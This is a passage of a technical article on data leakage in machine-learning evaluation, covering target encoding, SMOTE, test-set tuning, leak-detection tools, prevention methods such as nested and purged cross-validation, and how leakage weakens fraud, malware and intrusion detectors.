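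The leak's effect also depends on the type of model. In Sharma's runs, it added about 2.5 points for logistic regression and for a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies a case by the most similar training cases. It added only 0.74 points for random forests, which average many decision trees and can ignore many of the useless columns.

This leak would be negligible for a fraud model with 15 features and tens of thousands of payments. It becomes serious when a security team derives thousands of candidate features from a few hundred confirmed attacks.

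### Target encoding

A merchant number can take thousands of values, and most models can't use it directly. Target encoding replaces each category with the average outcome in that category, here the merchant's fraud rate. (The terminal risk in the Fraud Detection Handbook is a target encoding too, but one that uses only payments old enough to have labels.)

Say a merchant has $c$ payments in the whole dataset, with labels $y_1, \dots, y_c$, where 1 means fraud and 0 means genuine. One of them, payment $h$, is in the test set. An engineer who computes the average before the split gives that payment the feature value

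$$e = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} y_i = \frac{1}{c}\,y_h + \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i \ne h} y_i .$$

The payment's own label enters its feature with weight $1/c$, so if the payment is a fraud, the value is exactly $1/c$ higher than it would otherwise be. For a merchant with a single payment, the feature equals the label. Engineers often smooth the average by mixing in the overall fraud rate as if it came from $a$ additional payments, which lowers the weight to about $1/(c+a)$ but doesn't remove it.

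In the training rows, too, the merchant's average includes part of each row's own label, so the fitted model gives that column too much weight, and this raises the test score because the test rows have the same fault. At a live checkout, the payment has no label yet, so the merchant's average can't include it, and the model relies on a column that is now much less predictive. Like the leaky disputes field, this mistake can make the detector worse as well as inflate its score.

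To isolate the effect, Sharma added a category column that had nothing to do with the outcome, with about five rows per category. Any gain from it had to come from the leak. The AUC rose on all eight datasets, by 2.42 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 4.89. The interval is wide because the datasets differ so much: 9.79 points on a survey about extramarital affairs, where the clean models reached only 0.70, and 0.01 on a wine dataset, where they already scored 0.997 and had nowhere to go. Sharma then varied the size of the categories, using logistic regression:

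| Rows per category, $c$ | Weight of the row's own label, $1/c$ | Inflation in AUC points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 5.87 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.61 |

The weight falls 25-fold down the table, but the inflation falls only about tenfold. This is probably partly because the other labels in the average become less noisy as $c$ grows, which makes a small shift easier to detect.

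Roth found nearly the same average, +0.021, over 1,208 datasets with real category columns. When the encoding only replaced categories with arbitrary whole numbers, the leak added 0.0006, so almost all of the effect comes from the labels.

These figures may well be too low for fraud detection. In Sharma's datasets, between 32% and 63% of cases are positive, so one more positive in a category of 50 hardly stands out. Fraud is rare, so a single case makes a merchant's fraud rate stand out much more. Suppose frauds occur at random, every merchant has 50 payments, and the engineer encodes each merchant as its average fraud rate over all rows. The encoded column alone would have an AUC of about 0.58 if half of all payments were fraudulent, but about 0.84 if 1% were. Both should be 0.5, because the merchant has no bearing on fraud in this example.

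### Synthetic rows and copied rows

When one class is rare, a model can reach high accuracy by mostly ignoring it. A popular remedy, SMOTE, creates additional examples of the rare class by placing new points between existing ones. It takes a case $x_i$ and a similar case $x_j$ of the same class and computes

$$\tilde{x} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1,$$

with a random $\lambda$. From two frauds of 200 and 240 and $\lambda = 0.25$, it makes a synthetic fraud of 210. If the engineer runs SMOTE before the split, the real fraud of 200 may go into the test set while its synthetic relative goes into the training set, with the label attached. The model has then trained on a blurred copy of a test case.

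Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, compared ten kinds of classifier over 15 random splits of a public dataset of 7,043 customers of a fictional phone company, 26.5% of whom cancelled. When he applied SMOTE before splitting the data, 36.6% of the synthetic training points had at least one parent in the test set. This is about the share expected by chance, because with a fifth of the data held out, both parents stay in the training set with probability $0.8^2 = 0.64$.

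Roy scores the models mainly by F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the cancellations that the model caught, $FP$ the false alarms and $FN$ the cancellations it missed. The headline result is a rise of 13.1 points. This average includes runs that used no SMOTE at all and instead gave errors on the rare class a higher weight during training. With SMOTE alone, F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.84.

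Some of that rise comes from a change in the test set's class mix rather than from copied information. Because SMOTE ran before the split, the test set contained synthetic customers, and half of its cases were cancellations. A model that catches 60% of cancellations and wrongly flags 18% of other customers, which is close to the average clean model here, has an F1 of 0.57 when 26.5% of customers cancel and 0.67 when half do. So around ten of the 26 points could come from the changed mix. AUC doesn't depend on the mix, and it also rose, by 5.4 points averaged over the runs with and without SMOTE. But synthetic test cases may be easier to classify than real ones, and Roy's design can't separate this from the effect of having test cases closely related to training cases.

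His control runs are more convincing. When he used class weights instead of SMOTE but kept the other steps in the wrong order, F1 was 0.572, compared with 0.570 in the correct order. Scaling on all rows also made no difference when SMOTE was done properly. Applying SMOTE before the split raised F1 by 12.7 points on an Iranian telecoms dataset and by 30.5 points on a dataset of bank customers. With class weights, the wrong order again added almost nothing.

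On 777 datasets with a rare class, Roth found that oversampling inflated results by practically the same amount whether the added rows came from SMOTE or were exact copies. In an experiment with samples of different sizes, oversampling added 0.247 to the AUC at 50 rows and 0.069 at 2,000, the largest increases in that comparison.

Duplicates can also enter a dataset by accident, such as when a shop's system sends a payment twice after a timeout or a team merges two overlapping exports. If one copy lands in the training set and the other in the test set, the model can get the test copy right by memorizing its label. How much this raises the test score depends on how well the model can memorize individual rows. A decision tree can grow a branch for one payment, but logistic regression has only one weight per feature and must use the same weights for every row.

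When Sharma copied 20% of the test rows into the training set, AUC rose by 2.55 points for random forests, 1.35 for the nearest-neighbour model and 0.65 for logistic regression. Roth tested six kinds of model and also found that the inflation grows with a model's capacity to memorise. With 5% of rows copied, a decision tree gained 0.011 more than logistic regression, and with 30% it gained 0.064 more. An engineer who compares models on contaminated data will therefore tend to favour the one that memorises best, although memorising is a poor way to catch new frauds.

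### Picking the winner on the test set

Unlike the earlier mistakes, which happen in the data, tuning on the test set leaks information through the engineer's decisions, and the code can look correct. A team might train several versions of a model correctly, score them all on the test set, and report the best one's score. The team has then used the test labels to choose its model.

Suppose ten versions are equally good, with a true AUC of $A$, and each measured score is off by an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected best score is then

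$$E[\max] \approx A + 1.54\,\sigma .$$

With $\sigma = 0.02$, the team reports a result about 0.03 too high, because it picked the version that scored best by chance on this test set. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes on the same cases, so in practice the excess is usually smaller than the formula gives. This bias can arise even when all the fitting uses only training data. *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* describes studies that build many sets of genes from the training samples and then use the validation samples to choose the best set. It regards this bias as less severe than the bias from selecting genes on all the data.

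In Roth's experiment, the leaky pipeline took the best of $k$ configurations by test score, from a pool of 19, while the clean one picked a configuration at random:

| Configurations tried, $k$ | Change in AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.021 |
| 2 | −0.002 |
| 5 | +0.022 |
| 10 | +0.040 |
| 19 | +0.044 |

At $k = 10$ the score rose in 92% of the datasets. Part of the 0.040 gain is real, because some configurations are better than others and picking the best of ten beats picking at random even on new data. Roth estimates that about 90% of the gain is noise at the median dataset size, but that most of the gain that remains on very large datasets (0.035 at 100,000 rows) reflects real differences between models.

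The first row of the table casts doubt on the method. With only one configuration, there is no selection, so the two pipelines should tie on average. Roth attributes the gap of −0.021 to noise, but averaging over some 2,000 datasets should have removed noise of that size. The two pipelines must differ in some other way, and the +0.040 may be off by a similar amount.

The effect of random seeds is also uncertain. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, and changing it gives a slightly different model from the same data. Reporting the best of ten seeds added 0.045 to the score in Roth's main experiment. In a more detailed experiment on 1,965 datasets, it added 0.016 for random forests and nothing for logistic regression, whose training involves no randomness. The estimate that 90% of the peeking gain is noise uses the 0.045 figure. Using 0.016 would reduce that share to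 about a third. Tuning on the test set certainly inflates scores, but on this evidence the average inflation could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.06.

Using the test set to decide when to stop training also caused a smaller error of 0.008. When Roth combined four mistakes in one pipeline, their total effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects in 92% of the datasets.

### Models and data outside the benchmarks

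Both Roth's and Sharma's papers are single-author preprints. Roth used a language model as a principal tool for the analysis, programming and writing, and hasn't yet published the raw results. Roth also develops software meant to prevent the kinds of leakage the study found most harmful. Sharma's paper comes with scripts and raw results, but it uses only eight datasets, and several are so easy that a leak could not noticeably raise the scores. The two papers' agreement on scaling, target encoding and feature selection is stronger evidence than either paper's numbers alone.

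Both studies deliberately introduced the mistakes, one at a time, into tabular data with a yes-or-no outcome. They used classical models such as logistic regression, nearest neighbours and random forests. Neither tested neural networks, which can memorise a great deal, so duplicates may affect those models more than the reported figures suggest.

The main experiments also treat rows as independent, which payments aren't. In a separate experiment on 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, Roth compared random folds with a test in time order, using training sets of equal size. Random folds raised the AUC by 0.023 on average, but the effect was positive in only eight of the 14 datasets. For card fraud, it was 0.12 in a sample of 20,000 payments and 0.013 in the full set of 284,000. On such data, even the "clean" pipelines in the main experiments would score too high because they also used random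 folds, and the other leaks would add to that error.

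## How leakage is found and prevented

Roth and Sharma planted the leaks themselves, so they knew where each one was. An engineer who takes over a fraud detector with a suspiciously high test score has to search for leaks by examining the code, the data or the trained model. Each of these methods finds some leaks and misses others, so a detector that passes one kind of check can still fail on real purchases.

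### Reading the code

Static analysis means examining a program without running it. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, built a tool that follows each table of data through a Python program until the table reaches a command that trains or scores a model. Some operations on the way treat each row separately, such as replacing missing amounts with zero, and these are harmless. Averaging a column or choosing the best features combines rows, so it can carry information from test rows into training rows. SMOTE and similar methods create new rows that depend on old ones. The tool reports three kinds of leak:

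- Preprocessing leakage: the training data depend on a step that combined them with test rows.
- Overlap leakage: the same rows, or rows made from them, are in both sets.
- Multi-test leakage: the program scores models on the same data repeatedly and has no untouched test set.

Suppose a program standardises all payments, splits them into training and test sets, and trains a model. The tool finds a path from the full table through the standardising step to the training set. It also finds that the test rows came from the same table, so it reports preprocessing leakage.

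Yang and colleagues ran the tool on 107,603 public notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results and are the usual working environment of data scientists. They came from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the tool reported at least one leak in 29.6% of them:

| Notebooks | Number | Preprocessing | Overlap | Multi-test | Any leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 107,603 | 12.3% | 6.5% | 18.5% | 29.6% |
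| Popular | 920 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 15.9% | 20.9% |
| Tutorials | 1,157 | 3.9% | 2.9% | 11.3% | 16.2% |
| Course assignments | 7,576 | 13.9% | 7.4% | 22.0% | 33.0% |

To measure the tool's errors, the researchers labelled 100 random notebooks by hand. The tool could process 94 of them, which contained 59 leaks. It reported 41 leaks, of which 40 were real, so its precision was 97.6% and its recall 67.8%. The overall rate of 29.6% is therefore more likely too low than too high, although some multi-test warnings may be wrong because an untouched test set exists outside the notebook. Manual checking is also difficult. The researchers' first labels were wrong in seven notebooks, and in the full collection an average of 293 lines separated a preprocessing leak from the training command it affected.

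A warning doesn't mean the score is badly wrong. Scaling on all rows, one of the most common causes of warnings, hardly changes the AUC. When the researchers reran some of the notebooks, accuracy often changed only marginally.

Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković, in *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning*, aim to prove that a program has no leak between training and test data. They define the two sets as independent if changing one input row can change the training data or the test data, but never both. For example, a program might receive the amounts 3, 9, 9 and 9 and use the first two for training. If it rescales all four to the range from 0 to 1 before the split, the training set is (0, 1) and the test set is (1, 1). Changing the 3 to a 9 makes all the amounts equal, which changes both sets to (0, 0). If the program splits first and rescales each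 half separately, the same change affects only the training set.

The researchers use abstract interpretation, which replaces values with a rough description, because no computer can try every possible input. For each table, their tool records which file, columns and range of rows it came from, and marks it as tainted once a step such as averaging or scaling has combined its rows. The program passes if the training and test data come from separate rows and are untainted. The check caught a notebook whose author had ended the training rows one row too late, so one row was in both sets. Yang's tool treats such splits as correct and would have missed this error.

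On 2,111 notebooks from Kaggle, a site for data science contests, the tool raised 27 alarms. Four data scientists at Microsoft judged 25 of them to be real, for a reported precision of 93%. These 25 are sequences of notebook cells (blocks of code) from at most 16 notebooks. Urban and colleagues did not measure how many leaks the tool missed. Their proof covers a small model language, whereas the tool handles only part of Python. By default, the tool follows sequences of up to five cells, but the notebooks average 24. Yang's tool reported preprocessing leakage in more than 55% of the notebooks from two Kaggle contests. The five-cell limit may explain part of the difference between the two tools' results.

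Notebooks also let an engineer run cells in any order. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) notes that running them in the wrong order can mix training and test data even if the code is correct when run from top to bottom. Urban's tool therefore checks different execution orders.

*LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts Yang's analysis into an extension for a popular code editor and adds automatic fixes. One fix moves the split ahead of the preprocessing. When a test set has been used too often, the extension can only insert a placeholder for loading new test data, and the engineer has to find that data. The paper's example of this fix also scores the model on the new data without applying the feature selection, so engineers should review the automatic changes. Truong and colleagues relied on Yang's figures for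 detection accuracy and did not measure it again. They tried the extension on 31 files and had three students use it.

None of these tools can detect that someone filled in a column later. Suppose a program reads a dispute count from a file, splits the payments by date and fits every step on the training rows. For the stolen-card payment of 3 March, the file may contain the correct count of 1 or the leaked count of 4. The program is the same in both cases because the error happened in the query that produced the file. Yang and colleagues exclude leaked features and wrongly chosen splits from their analysis because finding them requires knowing what the data mean, and Urban and colleagues leave them to future work. Someone can also hide a leak from Yang's tool by saving a table to a file and loading it again.

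### Reading the data

Duplicates are the easiest leaks to look for in the data itself. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, describes a software package for biomedical research that compares rows by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(x, x') = \frac{\sum_j x_j x'_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j x_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j {x'_j}^2}},$$

and reports pairs above a threshold that lie on opposite sides of a split. In gene measurements from 2,015 ovarian cancer samples, pooled from 14 studies, it found 21,435 pairs above 0.995, although each test set was an entire study. Korkmaz argues that these duplicates did not inflate the score because samples from one study always stayed together. But a pair that crosses such a split must come from two different studies, so the argument doesn't apply to the pairs counted here. They make up about 1% of all possible pairs. Some may be repeated measurements of one patient, while others may simply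 be similar tumours.

The measure would work poorly on raw payments. It ignores scale, so a payment of 20 with 2 earlier purchases and one of 200 with 20 earlier purchases have a similarity of 1. Two customers who buy the same subscription may also have nearly identical rows. A search for accidental copies should compare the card, merchant, amount and time, and allow small differences in time.

A timestamp audit checks whether each value reached the database before the payment it describes. The engineer compares each value's arrival time with the prediction time and counts the late values in each column. Many databases keep only the current value, without an arrival time, so she can instead export January's payments in February and again in June. Any feature value that differs between the two exports has been overwritten. This method misses changes made before the first export. If the company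 keeps a log of the inputs its live detector received, comparing the training table with that log is better.

Dates don't help when one column is calculated from another. Adeniyi (2026), in *How to Detect Hidden Target Leakage in Public Datasets with Python*, used five columns of a file from the CDC, the US public health agency, to predict a sixth. The model reached an $R^2$ of 0.998, where

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

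$y_i$ is the true value, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ is the average. The model left only 0.2% of the variation unexplained, because the CDC had calculated the sixth column from the other five and the model had recovered the formula.

Emergency planners use the CDC's Social Vulnerability Index to find neighbourhoods that may need extra help in a disaster. The CDC takes 16 percentages from a census survey, such as the share of people in poverty, uses them to rank neighbourhoods on four themes, and combines the four ranks into one overall rank. It publishes the survey columns and all the ranks in the same file, which makes it easy to introduce leakage by mistake.

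Adeniyi wrote a program that rejects any feature used to calculate the target or calculated from it, whether directly or through intermediate steps. For example, if the target is the poverty rate, the program rejects a rank calculated from that rate, because the rank would reveal the target. The program needs a complete record of what each column was calculated from, which an engineer has to compile from the agency's documentation. Columns with a common source are harder to judge, because neither is derived from the other but each may still reveal a lot about the other.

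### Testing the model

Shuffling the labels tests the whole pipeline for leakage. The engineer assigns the labels to rows at random and reruns every step, including feature selection and target encoding. A pipeline without leakage can then beat chance on held-out rows only by luck. If the AUC stays well above 0.5 over many shuffles, labels from the test rows are leaking into training. A pipeline that selects features using all rows fails the test because the selection uses the test labels, as Hastie and colleagues demonstrated with random numbers.

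Shuffling the labels would not expose the recomputed disputes field, because it breaks the field's connection with the label just as it does for a legitimate feature. The test usually misses accidental duplicate rows too, since each copy gets its own random label. It also misses feature selection done on all rows if the engineer keeps the columns chosen with the true labels and repeats only the training.

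Researchers also use shuffling to judge whether a score could be due to chance. They compare the real AUC with the AUCs from $B$ shuffles:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : \text{AUC}_b \ge \text{AUC}_{\text{real}}\}}{1 + B}.$$

A small $p$ in a permutation test means that the model has found a signal, but the signal can be genuine or leaked. Korkmaz simulated 9,000 datasets, some without a genuine signal, and planted one of four leaks in most of them. To save time, he trained each model once and shuffled the labels against its fixed predictions. When there was no genuine signal, the test detected three of the four leaks in at least 85% of the datasets with 100 rows and in all the larger ones. It also gave a false alarm in 7.8% of the datasets without a leak. When there was a genuine signal, it gave a positive result in 84% of the datasets without a leak. Any useful fraud detector has a genuine signal,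 so a positive result is not evidence of a leak.

Models built on a single feature help find leaked columns. bioLeak scores each feature as $2\,|\text{AUC} - 0.5|$ and flags those that score at least 0.9 (an AUC of at least 0.95 or at most 0.05). In 50 simulated datasets, it always flagged a feature made from the outcome plus a little noise, and never flagged the features from the other three leaks. Korkmaz added a noisier copy of the outcome to the ovarian cancer data, and it scored only 0.54 (an AUC of 0.77). A lower threshold would have caught this copy, but in a fraud model that lower threshold might also flag legitimate predictors, such as a report that a card was stolen. The scan therefore gives the engineer a list of columns to investigate.

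Removing a suspicious feature and retraining shows how much the model depends on it. A large fall in the score is also what happens when an engineer removes a good, legitimate feature. A small fall doesn't clear the feature either, because other columns may contain the same information, as with the missing pneumonia codes in the INFORMS contest. When several things differ between two pipelines, the engineer should change them one at a time. Korkmaz did this for models that used the ovarian cancer data to predict survival:

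| Pipeline | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole studies held out, best 100 genes chosen in each fold | 0.610 |
| Whole studies held out, all 2,000 genes | 0.682 |
| Random folds, all 2,000 genes | 0.717 |
| Random folds, all 2,000 genes and three leaked features | 0.810 |

The first and last pipelines differ by 0.200, but 0.072 of that comes from dropping the gene selection, which was done correctly and leaked nothing. The three leaked features added 0.093. Changing the steps in a different order could give somewhat different shares.

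Comparing different ways of splitting the data can reveal leakage. The score was 0.035 higher with random folds than with whole studies held out. Random folds put samples from the same study in both the training and test sets, so the model can benefit from peculiarities of that study. Baygin and colleagues point out that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as only 30 independent cases if the model will be used on new people. Repeating random cross-validation would give a stable score, but it would measure performance on people already in the training data. For payments, an engineer can compare random folds with folds that keep each card's payments together, or with a split in time order.

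Comparing splits can miss a leaked column, because the column can be equally informative under every split. In another of Korkmaz's examples, 40 people had three measurements each, and the folds kept each person's measurements together. A feature containing the person's average outcome still raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.92. Comparing splits can also suggest a leak where there is none, since a lower score in time order may only mean that fraud has changed.

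The most general test for leakage is to freeze the model, score new payments as they arrive, and wait for the labels. A live payment has no future disputes in its record and no copy in the training set, so most leaks show up as a drop from the original test score. The test takes weeks, doesn't identify the leak, and can't by itself distinguish leakage from a change in the data. It also fails if the team exports the new payments from the same database a month later, because the export would again include the recomputed disputes. Even a live test would miss the leak from antibiotic orders in a sepsis model, because the orders reflect doctors' suspicions and are already in the record when the model scores the patient.

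### Preventing leaks

The basic rule is to fit every preprocessing step on the training fold only and apply the result unchanged to the held-out rows. For target encoding, the program can also divide the training rows into parts and compute each part's merchant fraud rates from the other parts, so that a row's own label doesn't affect its feature.

Standard software offers pipelines, which bundle preprocessing with the model and refit both in every round of cross-validation. Yang and colleagues found pipelines in only 5.5% of the GitHub notebooks they examined, and 18.1% of the notebooks with pipelines still had preprocessing leakage. In those cases, programmers had often left some steps outside the pipeline or used it incorrectly.

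Nested cross-validation prevents engineers from choosing a model on the data that will measure its performance. An outer loop holds out one part of the data. An inner loop divides the rest into folds, compares the candidate settings and picks the best one. The program then retrains with that setting and scores it once on the outer part. With $K_o$ outer folds, $K_i$ inner folds and $m$ settings, this requires

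$$K_o\,(K_i\, m + 1)$$

model fits. Five outer folds, five inner folds and ten settings need 255 fits, compared with 50 for ordinary cross-validation of the ten settings. The chosen setting may differ between outer folds, so the result measures the whole procedure for choosing a model. According to Baygin and colleagues, the extra work may add little if the model was fixed in advance and a large untouched test set is available.

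Purged cross-validation, which Marcos López de Prado developed for financial data in 2017, deals with labels that cover a period of time. Suppose a model predicts each day whether a merchant will suffer a fraud in the next 30 days, and April is the test period. The label for 20 March depends on events up to 19 April, and the label for 1 April depends on events from 2 April to 1 May. A fraud on 10 April makes both labels positive, so the model learns part of the test answer during training. Purging removes every training row whose label period reaches into April, here the rows from 2 to 31 March.

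If the training data also include rows from after the test period, the engineer purges overlapping labels there too and can add an embargo, a further gap to allow for lingering effects. With 1,000 rows and a 5% embargo, the engineer leaves out the 50 rows after the test period. Both measures reduce the amount of training data, and neither corrects a feature that contains later information.

The corresponding safeguard for features is a feature store, a database that stores each value with the time it became available and supplies values for both training and the live detector. The dispute count is correct only if the store records when each dispute arrived, not the date of the complaint.

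A sealed test set also protects against people who have a reason to inflate the score, such as a vendor selling a fraud detector. Yang and colleagues recommend that an outside evaluator keep the test data, run the finished model on it and avoid repeatedly reporting results to the developers. The evaluator should withhold the test inputs as well as the labels. Kaggle contests often release the inputs, and some entrants merge them with the training data before preprocessing. The evaluator should also build the test set from records saved at the time of each payment, because a sealed copy of an overwritten table contains the same leak as the original.

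| Leak | What exposes it | What can miss it | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature selection or target encoding on all rows | Code analysis; rerunning the whole pipeline on shuffled labels | Timestamp audit | Fitting inside the training fold |
| Scaling on all rows | Code analysis | Shuffled labels | Fitting inside the training fold |
| Repeated use of the test set | Code analysis, if the code contains every run; fresh sample | Duplicate search | Nested cross-validation; sealed test set |
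| Copied rows | Duplicate search | Shuffled labels | Removing copies before the split |
| Related rows, such as payments with one card | Grouped folds compared with random ones | Code analysis | Grouped folds |
| Labels with overlapping periods | Purged split compared with an unpurged one | Duplicate search | Purging and an embargo |
| Values filled in later | Timestamp audit; live scoring of new cases | Code analysis; shuffled labels; split in time order | Feature store with correct arrival times |
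| Feature calculated from the target, or the reverse | Tracing the calculations; single-feature models | Code analysis; grouped folds | Record of how each column was made |
| Someone's earlier suspicion, such as an antibiotic order | Scoring only predictions made before the order | Timestamp audit; fresh sample | An earlier prediction time |

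## Why leakage weakens malware and intrusion detectors

A company uses a detector's measured performance to decide what other protection it needs. Suppose the payment company's detector catches 95% of frauds in testing. The company expects 50 of every 1,000 attempted frauds to get through, sets its threshold accordingly, and stops phoning customers about large payments. If a leak inflated the test result and the detector really catches 80%, then 200 of every 1,000 get through, and the company no longer makes the phone calls that might have stopped some of them.

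This argument has three premises. Operators set thresholds and drop other safeguards on the strength of measured performance, leakage inflates the measurement, and real attackers then meet a weaker detector than the operator planned for. A modest error in the measurement can mean a large error in the expected losses. If $\hat R$ is the measured recall (the share of attacks caught) and $R$ the true one, the number of missed attacks exceeds the plan by a factor of

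$$\frac{1-R}{1-\hat R},$$

which is 4 in the example, although recall is only 15 points lower than the company believed.

Roth and Sharma measured the inflation on general datasets, and other studies have found it in malware and network traffic data. There is less evidence for the premise about dropping safeguards. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, a survey of 89 public datasets, report that only a fraction of network monitoring teams relied on machine learning in the early 2020s. Operators were reluctant partly because a single missed intrusion can be disastrous and false alarms are costly. An operator who keeps the old safeguards loses much less if a detector proves weak. But even a cautious operator has to choose between products, and leakage can make the worse one look better.

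Leakage is a security weakness, even though no adversary causes it and NIST's taxonomy of attacks excludes such design flaws. Many software vulnerabilities also begin as programmers' mistakes and become security problems because someone can exploit them. Attackers also change how often a detector fails. A weather forecast that is wrong on 10% of days will probably stay wrong on about 10% of days, because the forecast doesn't affect the rain. But if a detector catches nearly all frauds of one kind and none of another, thieves will move to the kind it misses, and its average recall will fall.

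The objection is partly valid when a leak affects only the test. The model is then as good as it would have been with a leak-free test, and all the harm comes from decisions based on the score. Other leaks change the model itself, and an attacker can exploit those leaks directly.

### Leaks that an attacker can use

A leaked field is often empty when the detector has to make its prediction, so the software fills in a default. Take the recomputed disputes field, and let $d$ be 1 if the record shows any dispute and 0 otherwise. Suppose a logistic regression trained on this field gives a certain suspicious payment the score

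$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(-2.6+3d)}}.$$

In the stored history, the victim has complained, so $d=1$ and the payment scores 0.60. At a live checkout, $d$ defaults to zero and the same payment scores 0.07. With a threshold of 0.5, the company would have blocked the payment in the test but lets it through in real use, so the thief benefits without knowing about the leak.

The result can be worse if the user supplies the missing value. A marketplace might train a model to spot dishonest sellers, with a "parcel delivered" field that couriers filled in as one of its inputs. When a new order arrives, no courier has visited yet, so the developers substitute the seller's own statement about the delivery. A dishonest seller can then enter the answer that the model associates with honest sellers. Both examples are invented, but they follow from how pipelines ordinarily handle missing values.

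An attacker can also learn which shortcut a model uses and remove it. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) measured how this affects programs that identify the author of source code. It used 1,632 files from 204 entrants in a Google programming contest, all solving the same eight problems. Most entrants had copied personal templates across their solutions, including code that the solutions never used.

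When the researchers deleted the unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods fell by 48%. A programmer who wanted to stay anonymous could do the same with a tool that removes unused code. When the researchers also removed it from the training files and retrained the models, accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original level. The original models had relied heavily on the templates, even though the files also contained more durable signs of each author's style.

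### An audit of 30 security papers

In the main part of their paper, which was due to appear at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, Arp and colleagues audited 30 papers from the previous ten years of the four leading security conferences, on topics from malware to online scams. They checked each paper for ten pitfalls, including problems with the data, such as unrepresentative samples, and with the evaluation, such as a missing comparison with simple methods or a failure to consider attackers who target the model.

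The pitfall closest to leakage is data snooping, which the researchers divide into three types:

- Test snooping means using the test set before the final evaluation, for instance to choose features or settings.
- Temporal snooping means ignoring the order in time, so that a model trains on later attacks and is tested on earlier ones.
- Selective snooping means cleaning the data with information that nobody would have in practice, such as removing outliers according to statistics of the whole dataset.

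They treat tuning a detection threshold on the test data as a separate pitfall, though they regard it as a special case of snooping. A network operator who copies a threshold tuned this way may get a very different rate of alarms, because real traffic is more varied than the test data.

Each of the 30 papers had at least three of the ten pitfalls. Data snooping was at least partly present in 73% of the papers, and unrepresentative samples in 90%. Two reviewers examined each paper independently, a third helped to settle disputes, and the reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt. The researchers also invited 135 of the papers' authors to comment. The 49 who replied, from 13 of the papers, agreed with 63% of the findings on average, and all accepted that at least one pitfall might affect their paper. The papers are not a random sample, so the percentages apply only to prominent work of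 that decade.

Arp and colleagues used Android malware to test how much an unrepresentative sample can matter. In AndroZoo, a large public collection of apps, about 80% of apps come from Google Play, but 70% of those flagged by at least ten virus scanners come from Chinese app markets. A researcher who samples without regard to origin will therefore get most of the harmless apps from Google Play and most of the malicious ones from Chinese markets.

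The researchers combined 10,000 harmless Google Play apps with 1,000 malicious ones, taken either from Chinese markets or from Google Play. They then trained a linear model on the features of two published detectors, DREBIN and OPSEQS:

| Detector and source of malware | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, Chinese markets | 0.994 | 0.968 | 0.964 |
| DREBIN, Google Play | 0.980 | 0.930 | 0.846 |
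| OPSEQS, Chinese markets | 0.972 | 0.822 | 0.883 |
| OPSEQS, Google Play | 0.948 | 0.713 | 0.734 |

DREBIN's accuracy hardly changed, but out of 1,000 malicious apps it would miss 154 instead of 36. The web address play.google.com was one of the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless. The model had partly learned to tell app stores apart, and a malware author could add that address to an app with almost no effort. Malware that gets into Google Play may also be harder to recognise for other reasons, so the shortcut may not explain the whole difference.

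### Testing in time order, with a realistic share of malware

Malware comes in families of closely related programs. Random folds usually put some members of each family in the training set and others in the test set, so the detector is tested on relatives of malware it already knows. A real attacker can release a new family. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, proposed three rules for a fair test of a malware detector:

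- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- Within each test period, the malicious and harmless apps must come from the same stretch of time.
- The share of malware in the test set must be close to its share in the real world.

In symbols, the rule about age is

$$\text{time}(s_i) < \text{time}(s_j) \quad \text{for all } s_i \text{ in training and } s_j \text{ in testing}.$$

Requiring malware and harmless apps to come from the same period prevents a model from telling them apart by age. If the malware dates from 2014 and the harmless apps from 2016, a model can separate them by whether they use functions that Android added in 2015.

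A higher share of malware in the test set raises F1 even when the detector stays the same, as synthetic cancellations did in the phone company's test set. Estimates of the share of Android apps that really are malware ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and Pendlebury and colleagues chose 10%.

The order of a team's records can accidentally change the share of attacks in the test set. Youssef (2026), in *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks*, ordered the same 1.6 million network records in two ways and tested on the last 15% each time. Attacks made up 68% of one test set and 25% of the other, and the detector that did better on one did worse on the other. On the 78,000 records in both test sets, the same detector led each time. The preprint is by a single independent researcher, but it shows how an operator could pick the wrong product because of how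 the test records were ordered.

Since a detector's performance changes from month to month, Pendlebury and colleagues summarise it with a measure called AUT, for "area under time":

$$\text{AUT}(f, N) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f(k+1)+f(k)}{2},$$

where $f(k)$ is the score, such as F1, in test month $k$, and $N$ is the number of months. Suppose F1 is 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30 in four successive months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.45, and their mean, the AUT, is about 0.62. A detector that never erred would have an AUT of 1. The measure makes detectors easy to compare but can hide a recent collapse, and an attacker in the fourth month faces a detector with an F1 of 0.30.

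The original study used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. DREBIN's F1 score was 0.91 with random folds and 0.58 under the three rules. The F1 score of MaMaDroid, a detector based on how an app's functions call each other, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

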